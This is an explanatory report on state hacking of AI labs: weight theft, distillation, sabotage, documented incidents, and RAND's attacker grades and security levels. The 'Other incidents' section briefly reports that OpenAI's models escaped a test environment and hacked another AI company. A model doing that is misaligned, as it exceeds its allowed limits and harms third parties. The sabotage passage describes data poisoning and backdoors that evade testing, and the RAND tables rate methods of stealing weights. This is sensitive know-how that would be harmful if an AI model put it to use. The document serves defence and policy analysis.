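# State-backed hacking of AI labs and AI supply-chain risk as a national-security question

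## What do states want from an AI lab, and what is a supply-chain risk?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Governments are also customers of these companies. US intelligence and defence agencies, for example, have used Claude since 2024. Foreign intelligence services therefore have much the same reasons to be interested in a frontier lab as in a maker of military aircraft. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) reports that a December 2026 report judged two of the labs poorly protected against these services.

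A state-backed operation is hacking, recruitment or sabotage that a government carries out or directs contractors or companies to carry out. The hard part is proving that a government directed an operation, and much hostile activity comes from a country without anyone having shown that its government ordered it.

Six government bodies in the United States and Britain share much of the official work on the problem:

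- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government and helps protect its military and intelligence networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage and computer crime inside the United States.
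- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models and works with the labs on standards.
- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, advises public bodies and businesses on cyber defence.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body inside government, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

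Critical infrastructure means assets, such as power grids and water systems, whose loss would gravely harm a country and to which governments give special protection, special duties or both. This status does not prevent intrusion. A study of how to protect AI models by RAND (2024), a US research organisation, noted that American intelligence agencies believe several foreign services can already penetrate and disrupt critical infrastructure in the United States.

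### What a frontier lab holds

An AI lab's most valuable asset is the file that holds its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. RAND called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they condense the computing power, data and accumulated know-how that went into training.

Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since surpassed by newer models. The same 2024 estimates put the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit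 into, but may be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

Model weights are also small enough to copy. RAND put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, which would fit on a single commercial hard drive. Two terabytes would take about four and a half hours to transfer over an ordinary one-gigabit office connection. That is a short time to steal the product of a nine-figure investment, but long enough for a watchful defender to catch the transfer, and RAND counted the size of the files as an advantage for defenders.

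A stolen copy of a model lacks most of the developer's safeguards. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training that shapes the model's behaviour, systems that detect harmful use as it happens, and a usage policy that customers accept. The detection systems run alongside the model, so a thief can run the model without them, and the usage policy binds only those who agree to it. Only the trained behaviour is part of the weights, and someone who holds them can weaken it with further training.

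A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model. It can lack control even over a copy it supplied to a lawful customer. The court treated as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it has supplied it for the US military's systems. With a thief, the developer also has no contract to enforce. RAND knew of one or perhaps two leading models that had already leaked beyond recovery, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

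Algorithmic insights are the know-how behind a model: training methods, design choices and code, some of it in documents and some in people's heads. They are less complete than weights, since a rival still needs the data and the computing power to turn them into a model. They are also harder to guard. An architecture takes up so little space that an engineer can carry it out in memory, as RAND pointed out, and many more employees need to know it than need to read the full weights. Weights can sit behind an interface that lets staff use them without copying them. Nobody has an equivalent for an idea that a research team has to discuss every day. (Training data matters less as a secret, because labs gather much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers.)

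Labs also hold customer data, which may include the questions and documents people submit and account records that identify them. In November 2025 a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, may have exposed the names, email addresses, approximate locations and organisation identifiers of people with accounts on OpenAI's developer platform. An intelligence service could use such data to learn who works with the technology and for whom, though it would not help anyone build a model. The most sensitive material may be held elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, cannot see the prompts that the Department of War (the current name of the US Defense Department) sends to Claude.

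The newest item on the list is a lab's unpublished findings about software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which used its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and it briefed senior US officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model. A lab that searches for flaws this way will know of some before the software's makers have fixed them. Until those flaws are fixed, the lab's records amount to a stock of zero-days, which are flaws open to attack because the people who could fix them don't know about them. A spy who could read the records would not need the model that found the flaws.

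### Theft, copying and sabotage

States can try to steal a lab's model, copy it through its public interface, or corrupt or disable it. News reports often conflate these three aims, although each requires different methods and leaves different traces.

To steal a model, an attacker has to get into the systems that hold its weights and copy out a very large file unnoticed. RAND listed 38 methods that could contribute, in nine categories, ranging from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Zero-days are useful to attackers because no update exists yet to fix these software flaws.

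Insiders also pose a risk. These are people with legitimate access, such as employees and contractors, who misuse it on their own initiative or because someone bribes, threatens or deceives them. The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed about several of the more exotic methods but generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger. The labs appear to agree. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and quoted the head of the intelligence firm Strider as saying that spies go after big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

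The victim of a theft may notice an odd login or an unusually large transfer, or it may notice nothing, since the original file stays where it was. According to RAND, most advanced intruders of this kind go undiscovered for years, and many of the national-security experts it consulted said the vast majority of top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. A short public record of thefts is therefore weak evidence that few have happened.

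Distillation is a way to copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in or having access to its weights, by training another model on its outputs. The copier needs accounts, money for queries, and the computers and staff to train its own model. Companies routinely distill their own models, but the complaint is about distilling a competitor's model covertly and without permission.

The victim sees the attack as traffic. Lawfare recounted that Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude, across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to Chinese labs, and that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could easily produce, so the pattern shows only when someone looks at the accounts together.

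Distillation usually produces an imperfect copy. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told federal agencies that such campaigns do not reproduce the full capabilities of the American originals, but let the copiers sell similar models for less and strip out safety mechanisms. The Washington Examiner article *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) misleadingly described this as foreign entities "cracking into" American networks. Distillation goes through the same interface that paying customers use, so even perfect security for a lab's weights would not stop it.

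Reports of state involvement need the same care. The memo by Kratsios referred to foreign entities "principally based in China". The Axios news article *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called them "China-backed actors", which is a stronger claim. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI went further than the memo. They accused six companies by name (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) and, as CyberScoop reported, described distillation as the core of Chinese companies' AI development strategy. But they said only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). That evidence alone is not enough to call the campaigns state-backed, because a government can be aware of a campaign without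 directing it.

A saboteur tries to make a model untrustworthy or unavailable. Disabling a model requires access to the machines, networks or power it depends on, and the victim notices at once because the service stops. An attacker can also corrupt a model by influencing what goes into it, for example by planting material in the training data so that the model misbehaves (data poisoning), or by adding a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Because labs collect so much training text from public sources, a poisoner might not need to enter the company's systems. A model with a well-made backdoor performs normally in every test that doesn't include the trigger.

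### Two meanings of "supply-chain risk"

To a security engineer, a supply-chain risk is the danger that a supplier's software, hardware, data or staff will give an attacker a way in. An AI lab rents computing capacity, buys chips, hires contractors and builds its products partly from open-source code that outsiders maintain. An attacker could get in through any of these, and the lab fully controls none of them.

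One example is the March 2026 attack on Axios, a code library (unrelated to the news outlet) that programmers use to send requests over the web. It is typically downloaded more than 100 million times a week. The attacker took over a maintainer's account and added a malicious component to two new releases, which stayed available for about three hours. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) attributed the attack to a financially motivated group with links to North Korea.

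During those hours, an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of the bad releases. The process had access to the certificate that proves to Mac users that an app comes from OpenAI, so anyone who stole it could have passed off malicious software as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the certificate had probably not leaked and reports no evidence that user data or intellectual property was lost. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. It traced the exposure to its own settings, which followed a movable version label instead of a fixed version and imposed no waiting period on new releases.

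Nothing in this account suggests that the attackers were targeting OpenAI. By mid-May, malicious code in another shared library, TanStack, had reached two employees' devices at the company. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) attributed the incident to a broader shift by attackers from single companies to shared software. Such attacks can reach a lab simply because it uses the same tools as other companies.

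In US procurement law the phrase has a second meaning. A supply-chain risk designation is a legal finding by a US agency that a vendor is a security risk, which bars or limits its products in government work. Two statutes matter here, and they differ in whom they cover:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The Secretary of Defense (now Secretary of War) | The head of a federal agency |
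| Whose conduct counts as the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subvert a national-security system, or maliciously add unwanted functions | Much the same to covered information technology, and also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What a finding allows | Excluding the vendor from supplying sensitive national-security systems | Barring agency contracts with the vendor, and subcontracts that use it |

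Both laws require the official to state in writing that the step is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Congress wrote these laws to address technical security risks. When it passed the older one, legislators feared that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. But an official's designation can take effect without anyone having found a flaw in the product. When the Department of War excluded Anthropic in 2026, the dispute was over the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the designation under § 3252 unlawful, in a case where the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. In *Anthropic PBC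 v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an exclusion under § 4713, reasoning that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had already stopped the model from doing what government users asked and might do so again.

Anyone who confuses the two meanings of "supply-chain risk" will misread both cases. OpenAI ran a poisoned library inside a sensitive process, which is a supply-chain problem in the technical sense, and the fix was to change some settings and replace a certificate. Calling OpenAI a "supply-chain risk" because of this would treat the victim as a suspect. Someone who hears that the Pentagon has declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk might reasonably suspect a foreign spy or tampered code, but the dispute was over who decides how the military may use the model.

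## Which attacks on AI labs are on record?

Few hostile operations against frontier labs are on public record. The best documented are a break-in at OpenAI in 2023, a phishing campaign against its staff in 2024, and a Google engineer's theft of documents in 2022 and 2023. A foreign government may have been behind the phishing, but the published evidence does not establish that one directed any of the three.

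### Two operations against OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and so did not get the model weights. This account comes from two anonymous sources in The New York Times article *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

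OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and the executives believed that the culprit was a private person and knew of no links to any foreign state. The New York Times did not report the basis for that belief. Since OpenAI did not call in law enforcement, its own attribution is the only one on record.

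Some employees drew a wider lesson. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, wrote a memo warning the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. He did not claim that a state had already stolen any. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and the company said his security concerns had not led to it.

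The phishing campaign is better documented, because OpenAI published its own account. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get someone to open a malicious file or give up a password. In May 2024 a source that OpenAI considered credible warned the company that a group known as SweetSpecter was emailing some of its employees at their work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the file inside would have seen a document listing ChatGPT error messages while a program called SugarGh0st RAT installed itself in the background. The program would have allowed the attacker to run commands on the machine, take screenshots and copy data.

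According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), its existing controls blocked the emails before they reached corporate inboxes, and the attempts to compromise employees' accounts failed. The targeting of employees' personal addresses is more worrying, because a company's mail filters do not normally cover them.

OpenAI also found that the attackers were using ChatGPT. It banned a cluster of accounts that ran on the same infrastructure as the phishing campaign. Their users had asked about software vulnerabilities, themes that would interest government employees, and attachment names that filters would not block. ChatGPT did not appear to give the group any abilities it could not have found elsewhere.

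Based on an outside source's assessment, OpenAI wrote that the accounts "likely" belonged to a "suspected China-based adversary". "China-based" describes only where the group works, and OpenAI did not say that the Chinese government had ordered the campaign. A state link is plausible, however, because the group had earlier targeted political entities in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, which fits intelligence-gathering better than ordinary crime.

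### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

The documents described Google's machinery for making models: its custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a specialised network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. A competitor might have learned from them how to build a data centre for training a model, though it would not have had a Google model itself. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up while he was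 still at Google. He then founded his own AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. They pointed to Ding's investor presentations, which cited China's national AI policies, and to his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he proposed to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. They also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled entities develop a supercomputer and custom chips. An FBI official called the verdict the first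 conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

On 20 August 2026, less than seven months after the verdict, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for insufficient evidence but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. At most, the ruling said, the evidence suggested that by the last months of 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). By then he had finished copying the files from Google's network but had not yet downloaded them to his own computer.

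Prosecutors usually prove such an intent with communications, payments or a documented relationship, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Evidence that a founder quoted national policy to investors and applied for public money is weaker, because a thief with purely commercial motives might do the same.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Press accounts differ on the fine. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gave it as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gave it as $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction.

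In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan, and on four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that invests in start-ups. It accused all five of taking part in, supporting or profiting from the theft. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explained that the law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The department therefore did not need the link to the Chinese government that the judge had found missing in the espionage case.

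### Other incidents in 2025 and 2026

More recent incidents have involved AI companies, but they don't show that a state set out to steal from one. The North Korea-linked attack on the Axios code library reached OpenAI in March 2026, but the attackers wanted money and OpenAI was one of the library's many users. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026), but these required no break-in. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026), but no government was involved.

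North Korea's fraudulent job applicants are a more direct concern for the labs. Its operatives use false identities to get remote technical jobs at foreign companies, and their pay funds the regime, so a frontier lab that hires remote engineers on high salaries is an obvious target. The US Justice Department said in June 2025 that North Korean operatives had found work this way at more than 100 American companies. Money is the main motive, but the FBI had warned in January 2025 that some of these workers also used their access to copy proprietary and sensitive data.

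Every lab in these cases is American, and so are most of the investigators. The list is therefore a poor guide to what states attempt against labs in other countries, including China.

### What CrowdStrike counted

Discussions of the threat often cite a figure from the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike (2026). The company reported in June 2026 that groups linked to China were responsible for more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector between April 2025 and March 2026.

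CrowdStrike's technology category is far broader than AI, covering computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software. The company published no separate share for AI developers, and the victims it described in its summary were not AI labs. One Chinese group targeted technology companies in East and Southeast Asia, especially mail systems that might give access to government communications. Another tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations in several sectors. These groups also want access to technology companies' customers, a reason to break in that has nothing to do with AI.

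The percentage also leaves out the most active state-backed group. CrowdStrike excluded Famous Chollima, its name for the North Korean job-fraud operation, because the volume of its activity would have skewed the data, as TechInformed reported. Yet that one group accounted for 47% of all state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions in the sector, meaning those in which a person works inside the victim's systems by hand. Adding it back changes the ranking:

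| Attackers linked to | Published share | Smallest number of intrusions that fits | Rough share with Famous Chollima included |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 58.5% | 24 | 31% |
| North Korea | 22% | 9 | 59% |
| Iran | 14.6% | 6 | 8% |
| Russia | 4.9% | 2 | 3% |

The last two columns are calculations from CrowdStrike's percentages. The third column shows that the published shares would fit a total of just 41 intrusions. Some larger totals would fit equally well, and CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't give the total. If it was as small as 41, reclassifying a few cases would move the headline figure by several points. The final column is only a rough guide because it assumes that "targeted" and "interactive" intrusions are the same set of events, which may not be true.

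CrowdStrike was also more careful in its analysis than in its publicity. The analysis called AI capabilities "likely" a high-value target for China, but the press release was headlined "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", and a senior executive said the findings demonstrated that AI capabilities were the prize. The published figures do not demonstrate that, because they cover who broke into technology companies, not what the intruders took. CrowdStrike sells protection against these intrusions, so it gains when customers take the threat seriously. That is a reason to rely on its data more than its publicity, but it doesn't make the data wrong, and few others see inside so many networks. A spokesperson for the Chinese Embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposes hacking and rejected "vilification and smears".

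### Google's statement and the intelligence assessments

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) stated that during 2025 Google had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the advanced persistent threat groups it tracks. Advanced persistent threat groups are skilled, patient hacking teams, many of which work for governments.

The two findings overlap by nine months and can both be true. CrowdStrike counted break-ins at all kinds of technology companies, whereas Google described attacks on the models themselves. An intruder who reads a software company's email would be included in CrowdStrike's count but not in Google's finding. A phishing message to a lab's employee might not count as a "direct attack" on a model either.

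Google's statement covers only groups that Google already tracks and activity it could observe, which presumably excludes most of what happens inside rival labs. As a developer of frontier models, Google also has a commercial interest in reassuring people. The statement covers 2025, so it is not evidence about the year since. Even so, Google has one of the best views of state hacking of any private company, and the same researchers were willing to name Chinese, Iranian, North Korean and Russian groups that used its Gemini model to prepare attacks on other targets.

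The researchers also suggested that direct attacks might be rare because attackers can distill a model instead of breaking in when the company sells access to it. Google saw frequent distillation attempts in 2025 but attributed them to private companies and researchers around the world, not to government hackers.

US intelligence agencies publish an assessment of threats to the country each year through the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates them. The latest, the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), describes AI as a "defining technology for the 21st century", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to senators in March and called China the most capable competitor in AI (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered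 to SSCI*, 2026). She said separately that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs would keep trying to get into government and private networks to collect intelligence, prepare for future disruption and make money, and that China and Russia were the most persistent.

Together, these two judgments give good reason to think that American AI labs are likely targets, but Gabbard did not draw that conclusion, and her statement did not mention theft from AI labs. An article in The National Interest (2026) praised the written assessment's treatment of cyber threats but complained that it hedged on specific ongoing operations. Public assessments of this kind are better evidence of what the agencies expect than of what has already happened to a particular company.

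### Could a state have stolen a model without anyone knowing?

None of the cases above is a confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state. RAND did not attribute the Meta and Mistral leaks to a foreign government. The Google engineer took documents, and the intruder at OpenAI took forum posts. OpenAI says SweetSpecter did not obtain anything.

A theft could still have happened without becoming public. Advanced intruders tend to go undiscovered for a long time, so the victim might not have noticed, and the labs' defences offer limited reassurance. In December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that both companies were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. That level is enough to keep out criminal gangs but not to stop skilled government hackers reliably.

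A victim that noticed might also have kept quiet. OpenAI did so in 2023, and the public learned of the break-in more than a year later only because two people told a reporter. That precedent may be a little out of date. In 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told The New York Times that the company's technology would probably not do great harm in someone else's hands, but the reviews reported in December 2026 warned of catastrophic misuse if thieves took the most advanced models. A lab would now find it harder to argue that a theft was a private matter, though it would also have more to lose by admitting one.

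The public record is also skewed toward failed attacks and thefts by insiders. OpenAI could publish the phishing campaign as a success for its defences, and prosecutors could try Ding because he was within reach of an American court. Successful remote theft, which worries analysts most, is among the cases least likely to become public. A foreign intelligence officer who copied a lab's weights from abroad would probably never stand trial, and the lab would have no success to advertise.

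The lack of public reports of stolen weights is still some evidence that US officials don't know of any such theft. The US government has readily publicised other cases in which American AI technology was taken. It named six Chinese companies over distillation, prosecuted Ding and then sanctioned his company. Officials who knew of stolen weights would have a strong motive to publicise the theft, although they might stay quiet to avoid revealing how they found out.

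How much the silence should change anyone's mind depends on how often such thefts come to light. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that some state has stolen frontier weights. If one in five such thefts would have become public by now, the absence of any public case lowers the estimate only to about 26%. If four in five would have, it falls to about 8%. If such thefts never become public, it stays at 30%. (The starting figure is invented, but the pattern holds for any other.)

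The estimate does not rise in any of these cases. People who believe that a theft has probably happened have serious arguments in the value of the weights, the skill of the attackers and the state of the labs' defences. But they cannot also treat the lack of any known case as evidence of the thieves' skill, because there would be no known cases if nobody had stolen anything either.

Stronger evidence would include an indictment of named intelligence officers, a lab's forensic report, or a foreign model whose weights matched those of an American one. Matching weights could expose a company that released a stolen model, but not an intelligence service that ran its copy in private.

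## How is a lab's resistance to state hackers measured?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 RAND study cited earlier, set out the five security levels that reviewers used to rate OpenAI and Anthropic in the findings reported in December 2026. The study sorts attackers into five grades, estimates which grades could use each of the 38 methods of theft, and describes the defences a lab would need against each grade.

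Most of the evidence is expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government national-security staff, and held workshops where specialists could debate the estimates. The study covers only the theft of model weights, so a lab could reach a high security level and still be vulnerable to data poisoning or sabotage.

### Five grades of attacker

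RAND calls its attacker grades operational capacity, or OC. Each one describes an operation by the people, time and money behind it, and by what the attackers already have when they start:

| Grade | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
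| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure or, for insiders, legitimate access |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups on ordinary operations | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access that the state has built up over decades |

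The same intelligence service can mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. The defence a lab needs therefore depends partly on how badly a foreign government wants what the lab has.

Insiders are in OC3 even though they may have little money or hacking skill. RAND grouped them with crime syndicates because robust protection against either takes a similar investment. The grades are cumulative, so a state operation can include a recruited employee as well as its own hackers.

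The budgets can mislead because a state that has already built a hacking tool can reuse it at little extra cost. The cost of developing the tool from scratch is then a poor guide to whether the state will use it.

### Thirty-eight methods of theft

The specialists scored each method from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80%. The table gives the range of scores in each of RAND's nine categories for three of the five grades:

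| Category | Methods | Examples | OC1 | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws, including zero-days | 1–3 | 2–4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, using exposed passwords | 2–3 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Flaws in encryption or login systems | 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings, poorly protected extra copies | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
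| AI-specific methods | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, distillation | 1–2 | 1–4 | 3–5 |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment | 1 | 1–2 | 3–5 |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-ins | 1–2 | 1–4 | 2–5 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised code, equipment or vendors | 1 | 2–4 | 4–5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates | 1 | 1–4 | 5 |

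Amateurs score 1 on 28 of the 38 methods, while top-priority state operations score 5 on 20 of them. The gap is widest in human intelligence, where amateurs score 1 on every method and the strongest states score 5. Even those states are more likely to succeed by recruiting an employee or finding a forgotten copy of the weights than by exploiting flaws in the access controls themselves.

RAND counted eight attack methods that only states could realistically use, although its table of scores appears to list nine. These methods include getting an agent hired and bypassing physical access controls. A company that plans only for criminals has no reason to defend against them.

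The specialists assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic protection, and they counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A complete theft would usually need several methods in sequence. The scores are therefore not the odds of stealing a frontier lab's weights.

Each score also covers only one operation. Suppose a state mounts ten operations, each with a 20% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts are not independent, because a company that catches one will look harder for the next, but a state that keeps trying can still get past a defence that stops most attempts.

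### Five levels of defence

Each security level (SL) is meant to withstand the attacker grade of the same number. RAND assigned a defensive measure to the lowest level at which the matching attackers had more than a 20% chance of using the method it blocks. The researchers then adjusted the results in several rounds with the specialists. Each level includes everything below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Representative measures | Independent layers of security |
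|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity at login, access logs, commercial security products | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access to weights, interfaces that make copying harder, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
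| SL4 | Most ordinary state operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with physical access, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material | 8 |

At SL3 a lab has to assume that some attackers already have access it doesn't know about. At SL4 it also has to stop trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and use specialised hardware to enforce the rules there. One SL4 measure is confidential computing, which shields data from the rest of the machine while a chip processes it. The specialists agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production use.

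RAND deliberately worded its definition of SL5 more weakly than those of the other levels. A system at one of the first four levels can "likely" stop its attackers, whereas SL5 requires only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system can stop them. In 2024 the researchers considered SL5 out of reach and expected that a lab would need help from national-security agencies to achieve it.

Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. If a well-guarded lab leaves a second copy of its weights on a poorly protected server, a thief can take that copy. The same model may need protection in up to five settings: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that customers run themselves. A lab can meet a security level in some of these settings but not others.

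The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most against states. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that a lab could not secure its weights without cutting access to perhaps a few dozen people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

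### Why a lab would cap outgoing traffic

RAND's specialists also disagreed heatedly about the SL4 limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought it would be extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

The time needed to copy a model over a network is

t = 8Pb / r

where P is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), b is the number of bytes that each takes up, and r is the speed of the connection in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. An illustrative model with one trillion one-byte parameters comes to 8 trillion bits:

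| Speed of outgoing connection | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 0.25 megabits per second | About a year |

These figures do not describe any particular lab and assume that the thief can use the whole connection. At the fastest speed, the thief could finish copying the model overnight, before anyone had read the alerts. At 10 megabits per second, the defenders would have more than a week to notice. At the slowest speed, the model might be out of date before the copying finished.

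A cap on outgoing data limits how much a thief can steal, even if nobody notices the theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes a hardware-enforced cap the backstop for all its other measures against theft over a network. According to the standard, the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that people legitimately need to send out.

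That condition helps explain the disagreement among RAND's specialists. A connection capped at 0.25 megabits per second can carry about 5,000 words of plain text every second, which is plenty for a research team reading a model's answers but far too little for a public chatbot with millions of users.

A patient thief can still steal a model if the bandwidth cap is too high. Someone who used only a tenth of a 10-megabit connection, to blend in with normal traffic, would finish copying it in about 93 days, and advanced intruders often go unnoticed for longer than that. A lab also has to do the calculation for the smallest version of the model worth stealing, because halving the bytes per parameter halves the copying time.

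A cap on network traffic can't stop an insider from walking out with a hard drive. Preventing that takes guards, searches and rules against working alone. A cap also doesn't protect information small enough to fit under it, such as a cryptographic key or a description of a training method.

### The SL5 Standard

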